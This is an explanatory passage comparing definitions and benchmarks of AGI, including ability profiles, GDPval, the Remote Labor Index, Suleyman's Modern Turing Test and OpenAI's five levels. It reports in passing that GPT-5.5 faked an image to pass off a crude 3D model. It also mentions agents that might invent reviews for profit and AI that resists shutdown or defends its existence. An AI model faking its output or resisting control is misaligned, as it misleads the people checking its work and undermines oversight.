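In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although developers had released much stronger models by then. The 57% is best read as a measurement of one model from 2025.

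*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) examines what GPT-5 lacked. Adam Khoja also helped develop the definition. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-5 scored 70.8%, up from 43.8% for GPT-4o, which was released fifteen months earlier; people average 88.9%. Models also did much better on a visual IQ test when they received the puzzles as text, which suggests that they had more trouble seeing the patterns than reasoning about them. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, but they thought long-term memory storage needed a breakthrough comparable to the first reasoning models of 2024. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. In a later note, Khoja was more confident in this forecast because of newer models.

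### How a total can hide a missing ability

Each of the ten abilities counts for 10% of the total, so a system with full marks on nine and none on long-term memory storage would score 90%. Despite this high total, it would forget every conversation, correction and instruction once the session ended. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example themselves, call the condition a form of "amnesia", and recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

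Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, traces the problem to the use of an ordinary average, which lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Fourati replaces it with a family of averages,

M_p = ((1/n) Σ s_i^p)^(1/p),

where s_i is the score on ability i, n is the number of abilities and p controls how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which for ten abilities means multiplying the scores together and taking the tenth root. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. Fourati's final measure is the average of M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1.

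The first two rows below are Fourati's results, based on an early version of the scores in which GPT-5 scored 58%. The last row applies the same method to the system with amnesia.

| System | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |
| Nine abilities perfect, one absent | 90% | 25% | 0% | 38% |

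Fourati is right that strength in some abilities should not make up for the lack of another, but the exact figures deserve little weight. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, and the results depend heavily on its size. A value of one millionth of full marks reproduces GPT-5's 16%, while one hundredth would give 39%. Fourati also notes that GPT-5's 24% is close to its scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, the grid puzzles, but this is weak support because the percentages measure different things. The ten separate scores are more informative than any of these averages.

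Acting over long periods counts for little in the total score. Planning is worth 1%, so a system that could not plan at all could still score 99%. The sample task is to plan a fourteen-day trip to three cities that fits the available flights. A model can do this in one reply, without booking anything or dealing with a cancelled flight.

Memory storage is more relevant, because it includes keeping to a user's preferences over time and carrying out a procedure learned earlier. Hendrycks and colleagues say that developers use very long prompts to compensate for missing memory storage, but that this fails on tasks requiring days or weeks of accumulated context. A system with full marks for memory might still remember its instructions without being able to carry them out. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "self-sustaining AI", for a system that can operate indefinitely, acquire resources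 and defend its existence. They say that such strategically important types of AI could arrive before or after AGI.

### Profiles against a sample of adults

Google DeepMind returned to the problem with a scheme that gives no overall score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties, drawing on psychology and neuroscience as well as intelligence testing. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and suppressing habitual responses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Social cognition includes negotiation and persuasion, which hardly appear in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll version.

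The method has three stages. Evaluators first give the system a wide range of tasks that test each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that no system has trained on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Evaluators then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and access to tools. Finally, they work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms on each faculty, and plot the ten percentages as a profile.

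The sample should be demographically representative of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Levels of AGI, the older scheme, uses skilled adults as its comparison group instead, though Morris, Legg and Allan Dafoe worked on both. If one adult in twenty can program, a system slightly better than a beginner might outperform 95% of the new sample on a programming task, yet rank near the bottom among skilled adults.

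Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. That understates the achievement, because most people aren't above the median in everything. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would score above the median on all of them. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so the true share would be larger, but still well under half. A system could therefore fall short of this profile and have no more weaknesses than most people in the sample.

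The scheme was published with hypothetical profiles and no results for any real system. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to build new evaluations.

Several of the faculties include abilities an agent needs for a long job, such as planning, maintaining a goal, sustaining attention, noticing errors and prospective memory, which is remembering to do something when the moment comes. The generation faculty covers using tools and controlling a computer. A weakness in any of these would be visible in a system's profile, which is an improvement on giving planning a weight of 1%.

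The profile doesn't show whether a system's faculties work together over a week. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a hundred-step task without a mistake only about 37% of the time, if errors are independent and it can't correct them. With good error correction, it could do far better. Burnell and colleagues treat testing on complete real-world tasks as a separate, necessary kind of evaluation. They expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks, but say that researchers still have to establish how the faculties relate to practical performance.

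### The case that general intelligence is already here

In October 2023, Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in the magazine Noema that the leading language models were already general enough to count as AGI. The models could discuss almost any topic, do many kinds of task, work in several languages, handle images as well as text, and learn new tasks from a few examples in the prompt. Morris and colleagues largely agree with them about what the models could do, and accept that generality is crucial. But they reply that performance must be measured too, since a model that writes code unreliably isn't yet good enough at writing code. They classify these models as Emerging AGI.

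Better models have weakened the objection about performance. In the Nature comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. In a Turing test in March 2025, people judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they judged the actual humans to be. Chen and colleagues add that language models have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, helped leading mathematicians to prove theorems, and generated scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed.

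The argument depends on holding people and machines to the same standard. Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence and point out that it comes in degrees. Every person has gaps, and nobody takes them as proof that the person lacks general intelligence. Morris and colleagues also allow for gaps, since they don't require success on every task. It would be unfair to demand more of a machine, and a rule requiring adequacy in all ten faculties would exclude a large share of humanity. Chen and colleagues also criticise sceptics who respond to each success by predicting failure at something slightly harder, which they compare to dogma rather than a scientific theory.

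*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), and considers their question a bigger problem than their answer. The switch matters because many people use AGI to mean a specific milestone with its own requirements. The 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Goertzel and Pennachin, required a reasonable degree of self-understanding and "autonomous self-control", along with the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was built. Someone could accept all the evidence in *Nature* and still doubt that the models meet this standard, especially if learning that disappears at the end of a session doesn't count.

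Another objection is that the comparison treats both people and language models as black boxes, even though engineers built the models and know that they work by predicting text. This objection is weaker against the three schemes, which all judge what a system can do and not how it does it. It also proves little by itself, since knowing how a machine produces an answer doesn't make the answer wrong.

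The absence of long-term memory is a harder case. Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as a critical deficit that keeps a system well short of AGI. But a person with severe amnesia can still reason, converse and solve unfamiliar problems, and few would say that such a person has lost their general intelligence, even though they couldn't manage a three-month project without a lot of help. If this description is right, Chen and colleagues can be correct about general intelligence without having shown that AI can pursue a goal for months. Most of their evidence comes from conversations, exams and research problems, in which people set the question and check the answer.

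## General intelligence measured by paid work

Some definitions measure AI by the jobs it can do instead of by exams or ability profiles. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" as a substitute for the Turing test. A machine would pass by doing the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of jobs that machines could do acceptably would measure progress towards human-level AI. Nilsson hoped researchers would build systems that start with modest abilities and learn a job through training, as a new employee does, rather than write a separate program for each job.

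Later definitions kept the interest in work or its effects but changed the standard.

| Definition | What counts | Comparison | Autonomy required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test | Share of human jobs | Acceptable human work | Yes, as far as the job requires it |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | "Humans", unspecified | Yes |
| High-level machine intelligence | Every task | Human workers, on quality and cost | Yes, machines work unaided |
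| Transformative AI | Change in society | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | No |
| Powerful AI | Skill in most relevant fields, plus long independent work | Nobel Prize winners | Yes |

OpenAI's 2018 charter has the best-known definition of this kind, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could refer to the number of tasks, the hours people spend on them or the wages they earn, and whether a system qualifies could depend on which measure is used. Sarma and colleagues use a similar definition that does not require autonomy, so a system that needed close supervision could meet their definition but not OpenAI's.

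In surveys, AI researchers forecast the arrival of "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites a survey in which respondents gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. They gave the full automation of labour a 50% chance only by 2116. Sarma and colleagues say the later milestone also requires economic deployment, but respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so it is unclear why full automation would take another 69 years. The gap mainly suggests that forecasts about work are very sensitive to wording.

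Karnofsky's "transformative AI" is defined by its impact, so a brilliant system that nobody used wouldn't qualify. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of his at Open Philanthropy, made the idea easier to measure by asking about software that would speed up world economic growth roughly tenfold, to 20–30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable. Her version therefore depends on what the software is able to do, even if few people actually use it.

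Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". In a 2024 essay, he described it much as an employer might describe the person it wants to hire. The system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, have every interface available to a person working remotely, and work alone for days or weeks, asking for clarification as needed. It would have no body but could control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Amodei also includes the ability to run millions of copies at many times human speed, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and which no single job could test.

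### Why count work

People care about AI partly because it may change who earns a living and how, and a definition based on paid work addresses that concern directly. Work also leaves evidence, because clients accept or reject the result and pay a price for it. Those prices already provide rough weights for different tasks, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula can't weight tasks until someone chooses a reference machine. A whole job also requires many abilities to work together, which a profile of ten separate scores can't show.

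Paid work is a difficult measure of general intelligence because valuable work changes as machines take it over. Most American workers farmed in 1800. Machinery has since taken over most of that labour and people have moved to other jobs, but farm machinery isn't considered generally intelligent. A test based on whatever people still do for pay would keep shifting towards work that machines hadn't taken over. Even if machines surpassed people at everything, people could still earn money by specialising in tasks where the machines' lead was smallest, which economists call comparative advantage. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's Jack Clark, describes the economic question as one of AI capability expanding against human comparative advantage. Revelio Labs (2026), a company that sells workforce data, reports that the mix of activities in the economy has recently shifted sharply, mostly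 within occupations.

A test designer can avoid this problem by fixing the list of tasks, much as statisticians fix a basket of goods to measure inflation, but the list then gradually stops matching the economy.

Adoption also lags behind ability. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which introduced OpenAI's test of professional work, treats adoption rates and growth figures as lagging indicators because electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. Generative AI has spread faster, reaching about 53% of the population within three years, sooner than the personal computer or the internet (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026). But widespread use doesn't show that AI is replacing labour, since a lawyer who drafts letters with a chatbot is still working as a lawyer. *Definitional alignment* concludes that, without evidence of such replacement,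 economic definitions can't settle whether the systems of 2024 and 2025 qualify. That is fair for definitions that depend on economic effects, but it seems too cautious for OpenAI's charter, because "outperform" refers to ability, which researchers can test by comparing finished work.

Physical work is the largest gap between these definitions and the tests based on them. High-level machine intelligence covers every task, including physical ones, and the charter doesn't exclude physical work. Whether a purely digital system could satisfy the charter depends on how much of the economy's value comes from work at a computer. The two main tests leave physical work out, so a system could get full marks on both without being able to do a job such as cleaning hotel rooms.

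### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Patwardhan and colleagues built GDPval from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within them they chose 44 occupations that account for a large share of wages and consist mainly of digital tasks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a client's quote from a pricing spreadsheet.

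For a public set of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled human and AI products and picked the better one or declared a tie. A model's score is the percentage of comparisons it won or tied. The blinding was imperfect because experts could recognize a model by its style.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on projects that professionals had already completed, mostly for clients on the freelance platform Upwork. An agent receives the brief and the input files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass. A second measure, "autoflation", is the fall in the total cost of the projects if each goes to the cheapest person or system that can complete it.

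| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations | 240 projects in 23 categories of work |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical product | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, videos, audio, designs |
| Best first result, 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Best result, February 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 4% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
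| Latest result against human work | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

The 84.9% comes from an aggregator, *LLM Benchmark Watch*, and OpenAI's later launch announcements give no newer comparable figure. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports only scores on GDPval-AA. This variant, made by the firm Artificial Analysis, ranks models against one another, so it can't show how their work compares with a professional's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has no GDPval result. Mercor, a company that builds evaluations, lists five recent models that score 79–86% on the public tasks but only 58–65% on its extended version. Developers may have tuned their models to the public tasks, or Mercor's version may be harder.

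On the Remote Labor Index, the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% means about 38 completed projects instead of six. More generous test conditions probably account for some of the rise. Agents originally had an hour per project, according to Brand and Burnham, and a budget of $30, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an agent now gets up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticises its work until it improves. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, not far below the $200 median cost of having a person do it. The leaderboard has no score for GPT-6 Astra, so 15.8% may understate what current systems can do.

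Human grading is slow and expensive, but it still seems necessary. An automated judge tried by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom that was supposed to come from a 3D model. The 3D model was crude and untextured, but a judge had to open the file to notice.

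### Why the two tests disagree

The gap appears even when the same system is tested on both. In 2025, GPT-5 passed 1.67% of the freelance projects. TechCrunch's *OpenAI says GPT-5 stacks up to humans* reports that it scored nearly three times GPT-4o's 13.7% on GDPval that year.

Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the gap to GDPval's instructions being more detailed than the briefs real clients write. Instructions do matter, since Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less context. But they can't fully explain the gap, because Mazeika and colleagues checked that each brief contained enough information to complete the project and excluded work that required talking to a client. Brand and Burnham consider both tests cleaner than ordinary office work.

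Brand and Burnham instead point to the longer projects and the multimedia products. The Center for AI Safety later found that success rates did not fall as human completion time rose, which is evidence against length as the cause. The type of product looks more important. Language models are good at text and increasingly good at spreadsheets, but to make a 3D animation they have to operate specialised software and judge the result by eye. In some of the tests they also had to use free substitutes for programs such as Photoshop.

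Whole projects are also harder to pass than single deliverables. One freelance project required a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. If an agent matched the professional on each of the six pieces half the time, and its successes were independent, it would complete the whole project less than 2% of the time. If it matched the professional three-quarters of the time, it would complete the project about 18% of the time. Real pieces aren't independent, and many projects have fewer of them, but the example shows how a system could be close to parity on individual documents and still fail nearly every commission. Scale Labs found that 35.7% of failed projects were incomplete, with missing files or truncated videos, and that 45.6% were of poor quality.

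Neither score measures the share of paid work that AI can do. Brand and Burnham expect a system with a perfect score on both to change jobs more than replace them, with people spending less time producing work and more time delegating and checking it. The tests also cover only part of what the charter means by "highly autonomous". In both, someone else has already found the client, agreed the price and written the brief. The agent doesn't have to keep a business going for months or turn a profit, which Suleyman's Modern Turing Test would require.

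### The AGI clause in the Microsoft–OpenAI agreement

For several years, the definition of AGI affected the value of Microsoft's contract with OpenAI. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received a licence covering only the technology OpenAI developed before AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when it had reached AGI, so OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration, at Microsoft's expense.

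In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial threshold for AGI in 2023. OpenAI would reach it when it had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits, the maximum its earliest investors were due. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* gives the figure as revenue and calls the definition more mercenary than highbrow. The threshold is a poor measure of intelligence because a company might reach it by selling an unremarkable product to enough people, and might never reach it with a far better system if competitors offered something similar for less. It was attractive because accountants can count profits, although someone would still have had to judge whether a system was *capable* of generating them.

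The companies changed the arrangement in October 2025. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's licence to models and products would run until 2032 and would now include those developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. *Definitional alignment* argues that a definition is less suitable as a public standard if its author profits from a particular verdict, though this doesn't make the definition false. Giving the final decision to a panel instead of OpenAI dealt with that problem, but the companies' announcement didn't define AGI, so it left open what the experts should look for.

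The panel lost its role six months later. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, its payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* confirms that the AGI clause is gone. Brockman said in September that AGI had arrived, but by then the payments between the two companies no longer depended on whether it had.

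## Artificial capable intelligence and other proposed middle stages

Mustafa Suleyman proposed the Modern Turing Test in *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar. Passing the test would mark the start of a stage he calls artificial capable intelligence (ACI). Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, was running the start-up Inflection AI when the book came out, and now heads Microsoft AI.

### Suleyman's argument

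The case for naming this stage has four steps.

1. Public debate is stuck at two extremes. According to Next Big Idea Club's *The Coming Wave*, a summary of the book, people discuss either the machine learning already in their phones or a speculative AGI that might arrive at some hazy future date.
2. Questions about consciousness distract people from what AI will be able to do in the next few years.
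3. The best-known test of machine intelligence doesn't measure this. A chatbot can pass Turing's test by imitating human conversation. Suleyman told Bloomberg that a pass reveals nothing about what the system can do or whether it can plan, according to Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated*.
4. The practical effects of AI matter most, so people need a name for the point at which those effects become large. P2P Foundation's *Artificial Capable Intelligence* quotes the book's definition, "the point at which AI can achieve complex goals and tasks with minimal oversight".

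Suleyman also gave an economic reason to expect large effects from systems without bodies. Information Age's *A new Turing test should see if AI can make money* describes a magazine column in which he wrote that most of the world's economic output passes in some way through screens, which an AI could also use.

The second and third steps hold up well, and Morris and colleagues take the same view. The first is much less convincing now that senior people in the industry say AGI has arrived. There is still a case for naming systems that have large effects, but it is less clear that they form a *middle* stage, because that depends on AGI coming later.

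Of the definitions so far, ACI comes closest to treating agentic systems as a category of their own. It requires performance, some generality, autonomy and the ability to act. But Suleyman didn't specify how complex the goals must be or how little oversight counts as minimal. In his column, he imagines an AI that can lobby, sell, manufacture, hire and plan for a company, with a small team of managers "to oversee, double-check, implement", which could be a good deal of oversight.

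### The Modern Turing Test

The test is more concrete than the definition. *Notes about The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman* quotes the instruction an AI would have to carry out, starting with $100,000: "Go make $1 million on Amazon in a few months."

According to a Bloomberg report quoted in Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again*, the system would have to research a business opportunity, draw up plans for a product and find a manufacturer on a site such as Alibaba. It would then write a listing and sell the product on Amazon or Walmart's website. Suleyman's column adds negotiating contracts, dealing with logistics companies and running marketing campaigns. Booking a courier would be one of hundreds of tasks, and a mistake in the product's design would affect nearly all the later ones.

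In March 2023, the writer Jackson Fall gave GPT-4 a budget of $100 and asked it to act as an entrepreneur. It told him to buy a cheap domain name and set up a website about eco-friendly products, with links to online shops. Information Age reports that Suleyman wanted much more from AI than "outlining a strategy and drafting some copy".

He expected progress to be fast. *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his forecast that within a year an AI would pass with a few minor human interventions, and that within three to five years one would probably pass without any. Five years from the book's publication is 2028. Fortune reported a forecast of two years and didn't distinguish between passing with and without human help.

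### Where the stage ends

The book's descriptions of ACI differ on its upper limit. The glossary on the website of *The Coming Wave* places it between AI and AGI, when systems can do many kinds of difficult work but remain "a long way from being fully general". The passage that P2P Foundation quotes describes a middle layer that begins when a system passes the Modern Turing Test and ends before systems display "runaway 'superintelligence'". A system that beat the best people at every cognitive task but remained under its developers' control would be above ACI according to the glossary but still within it according to the passage.

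The glossary also sets an unusually high bar for AGI, which must perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. That is close to what Bostrom means by superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues would call a system AGI if it matched a well-educated adult on their ten abilities, and OpenAI's charter requires superiority only at most economically valuable work. A system could satisfy either of these definitions and still fall short of AGI in Suleyman's glossary. If it could pursue complex goals with little oversight, it would be ACI. Much of what other people call AGI therefore falls inside his middle stage. (A system just below the glossary's bar for AGI might belong to neither category, because it would no longer be "a long way" from full generality.)

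Writers also order the stages differently. Suleyman presents ACI as a stage before AGI, while Morris and colleagues match it to their Competent level of AGI, which makes it a form of AGI. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived with the first language models, which would put ACI after it.

Suleyman's own vocabulary has shifted too. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) wrote that people often see AGI as the point where AI can match human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence as going far beyond that. This definition puts AGI at a lower level, so it now covers the top of the range that ACI used to cover.

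### Profit as a measure

Morris and colleagues liked ACI's emphasis on complex tasks that people value, which may resemble real life more closely than many benchmarks do. They saw a similar emphasis in five tests proposed by Gary Marcus, which include understanding a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. But they considered ACI's money-making test narrower than OpenAI's "economically valuable work", and they warned that a system whose only goal is profit might pursue it in harmful ways. An agent might reach $1 million sooner by selling unsafe goods or inventing customer reviews. An examiner could reduce this risk by requiring the agent to trade lawfully and auditing the business before deciding whether it passed.

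Other critics objected to using money at all. Hackaday's *The Turing Test Is Dead* (2023) called the idea "particularly capitalistic", and Gizmodo attributed it to "the wealth-obsessed realm of big tech". More usefully, Language Log, a blog by linguists, pointed out that people in other fields might define capability by success at their own kind of work, such as managing a lawsuit, running and publishing a psychology experiment, or overseeing a home renovation.

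Kenny Easwaran gave the best reply in a comment under that post. He argued that the test is meant to detect whether a system will make a big difference in the world by itself, not whether it has human-level intelligence. Anything that can reliably turn $100,000 into $1 million, he reasoned, will soon have a lot of wealth and power. If each tenfold increase took four months, the original stake would grow to $100 million in a year, although the market for most products would run out long before then. Suleyman's column supports this reading, since he wrote that he didn't want to know whether the machine was intelligent "as such". But the reply doesn't fully answer the blog's objection, because a system that could manage lawsuits but couldn't sell kitchenware would also make a big difference.

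Most people would also fail the Modern Turing Test. Hackaday concluded that, by this measure, most people aren't intelligent, and Language Log noted that many capable people would be bad at the game or choose not to play. This would be a serious problem for a test of human-level intelligence, but it matters less for a test of economic impact, because a machine can have effects that few people could.

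Still, the objection shows that the test is stricter than the definition. Someone who runs a building site achieves a complex goal with little oversight, but probably couldn't make $900,000 in a few months from an online shop. A system with comparable skills would meet Suleyman's definition of ACI but fail his test. Passing the test makes more sense as strong evidence of ACI than as a requirement for it.

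### How much luck could explain

Hackaday also suggested that a spreadsheet script could pass by choosing mutual funds, given enough time. At a 7% annual return, this would take about 34 years, so a deadline of a few months rules it out.

Luck is harder to exclude. Seth, a commenter on Language Log, pointed out that a product's success depends on many things besides the seller's skill. For example, nearly all novelty gifts fail, but one that catches a trend can make a fortune.

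Suppose that a system ignores business altogether and stakes its $100,000 on a fair gamble, meaning one that neither gains nor loses money on average. If the prize is $1 million and a loss leaves nothing, the chance of winning must be one in ten, because

0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000.

If the system can't borrow, splitting the money into a series of smaller fair bets can't improve these odds. A gambler with no skill or advantage can therefore expect to pass at most one time in ten, and a single pass proves little. A company that ran five independent attempts at those odds and published only the best would have a pass to report 41% of the time.

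Reporting every attempt makes luck a much weaker explanation. The chance that a gambler passes at least three times out of five is

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9%. Compare the gambler with a skilled system that passes half the time. That system is five times as likely as the gambler to pass a single attempt, but about 58 times as likely to pass at least three out of five.

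The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Five copies of the same model might all choose the same fashionable gadget in the same month, and succeed or fail together. Five attempts would also need $500,000 in capital. Requiring success every time would be too strict, because, as Hackaday notes, people who have built and sold a successful company often fail with the next one. Examiners could learn more from each attempt by checking the records, which would show whether the money came from customers or from a bet.

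Suleyman's high target also offers some protection against passing by luck. A fair gamble multiplies the stake by *m* with probability 1/*m*, so half of all gamblers would pass a test that required only doubling the money. But raising the target also fails more systems that are competent but not spectacular at business. An examiner could avoid some of this trade-off by setting a lower target and running more attempts.

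### Suleyman's later statements

Since moving to Microsoft, Suleyman has put more emphasis on limiting autonomy. In November 2025 he announced that his division would build "humanist superintelligence", which he describes as very advanced AI that works in the service of people, tends to specialise in particular domains and operates within limits. His main example is medicine, where a Microsoft system solved 85% of the diagnostic case challenges published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors solved about 20% at most. Humanist superintelligence has higher performance than ACI but is less general and less autonomous. However, another of his examples, an AI companion for everyone that helps them learn, act and feel supported, is not specialised in a single domain.

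In January 2026 he argued again for limits in a post on X. NDTV Profit's *You Can't Steer Something You Can't Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* explains his distinction between containment, which means enforcing limits on what a system can do, and alignment, which means getting it to act in humanity's interests. He thought alignment without containment amounted to asking nicely. On a podcast, he used the term "the anti-goal" for a superintelligence that improves itself, sets its own objectives and operates independently of human control.

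Microsoft turned these ideas into a draft code of conduct in September 2026. The company says it will build something useful and safe even if that means compromising on "ultimate generality, autonomy or capability", according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft joins AI firms calling for caution with cutting-edge models*. The code forbids models to expand their own goals or resist shutdown, and requires them to fail a task rather than break a rule to complete it, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*.

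Two days later, Suleyman (2026) argued in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* that AI systems must remain tools for accomplishing "goals set by humans". According to Eastern Eye's *AI Could Become a ‘New Silicon Species’, Says Mustafa Suleyman*, he then told the BBC that companies developing AI that can create its own objectives, earn money and own assets were "seeding a new silicon species" that would compete with people for resources.

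The 2026 warning is about systems that choose their final goals and keep what they earn, so it doesn't contradict the Modern Turing Test, in which an AI receives $100,000 and earns a great deal more. In that test, a person sets the goal, supplies the money and would presumably keep the profit, while the system chooses only intermediate goals, such as which product to sell. Suleyman also saw danger in ACI from the start. He wrote in his 2023 column that a pass would be "a warning that we are in a new phase for AI", and *Book review* notes that the book advised against autonomy and self-improvement, though in only one sentence.

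Suleyman's statements on autonomy are harder to reconcile. Bloomberg's 2023 report presented ACI as a more achievable and meaningful short-term goal than AGI, and the test as a "new north star for researchers". Passing the test included operating with minimal oversight. By 2025 he was promising AI without "high degrees of autonomy". This isn't a contradiction, because someone can consistently define a threshold and hope that nobody crosses it carelessly. But the test was presented as a goal for researchers, and Suleyman now wants them to hold back from much of the autonomy that goal involves.

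The gap between ACI and the systems he fears may also be small. A system that could pass the test would be able to earn money and run a business. A company might only need to give it an open-ended goal and control of its own bank account to turn it into something like his "silicon species", without changing the model.

He has also changed how he treats consciousness. In 2023 he considered it a distraction, but in 2026 he wrote a long essay arguing that AI systems don't have it. He returned to the subject because he thinks training systems to believe they might be conscious would make them much harder to control.

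### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI drew up its own set of stages in 2024. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them from a document that Bloomberg had obtained:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which can take actions.
4. Innovators, which can aid in invention.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of an organization.

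OpenAI executives told employees that the company was at level 1 and close to level 2. In *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, Goldman (2024) reports that they described level 2 systems as able to do basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools. According to Quartz, level 3 systems would act for a user over several days. ACI covers more than one of these levels. The Modern Turing Test goes beyond level 3 because it lasts for months and involves a whole business, and Suleyman's picture of an AI that does everything a company can do is close to level 5.

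AGI doesn't appear on the list. Goldman wondered whether OpenAI would declare AGI at level 4, level 5 or a level not yet announced, and suggested that the company might prefer to leave this open. *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the higher levels already describe forms of superintelligence.

The post mainly objects that these are different applications of AI rather than levels, because a system could reach a higher one without reaching those below it. Many people without a doctorate work independently, and grocery stores and taxi companies operate without anyone on staff who has one. Similarly, an AI might be able to run an organization without being able to invent anything.

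Later results support this objection. Language models already contribute to mathematical and scientific discoveries, which looks like level 4, but agents still fail most of the projects on the Remote Labor Index, so level 3 is far from complete. OpenAI could reply that it was predicting the order in which each kind of system would become useful. But then a system could reach one level without having the abilities listed at lower levels, whereas a level on the grid of Morris and colleagues is meant to guarantee the performance required at the levels below it.

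### Adaptation without human tuning

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) also places a missing stage between narrow AI and AGI, but defines it by how much human work a system needs before it can do a task. Developers of a machine learning system choose its hyperparameters, which are settings the system doesn't learn from data, such as the type of model, its size and how quickly it learns. Kriuk estimates that a typical project involves at least fifty such choices. People often have to revisit them when the task changes.

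A system has artificial adaptive intelligence to the extent that it meets three conditions across a range of tasks. It must perform about as well as a system that people have tuned specially for each task. Its human-chosen settings must stay the same from one task to the next. And it must reconfigure itself on the basis of what it works out about the task, which excludes a fixed model that learned everything in advance. Learning from examples in a prompt can count as reconfiguration. Kriuk scores progress with an "adaptivity index":

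α = (1 − h/h_max) · ρ

Here *h* is the average number of settings people must choose for each task, h_max is the number for a fully hand-tuned system, and ρ is the system's performance as a fraction of the hand-tuned system's. If the hand-tuned system needs 50 settings, a system that needs five and performs 90% as well scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. One that needs none but performs 60% as well scores 0.6. The hand-tuned system itself scores 0, regardless of its performance.

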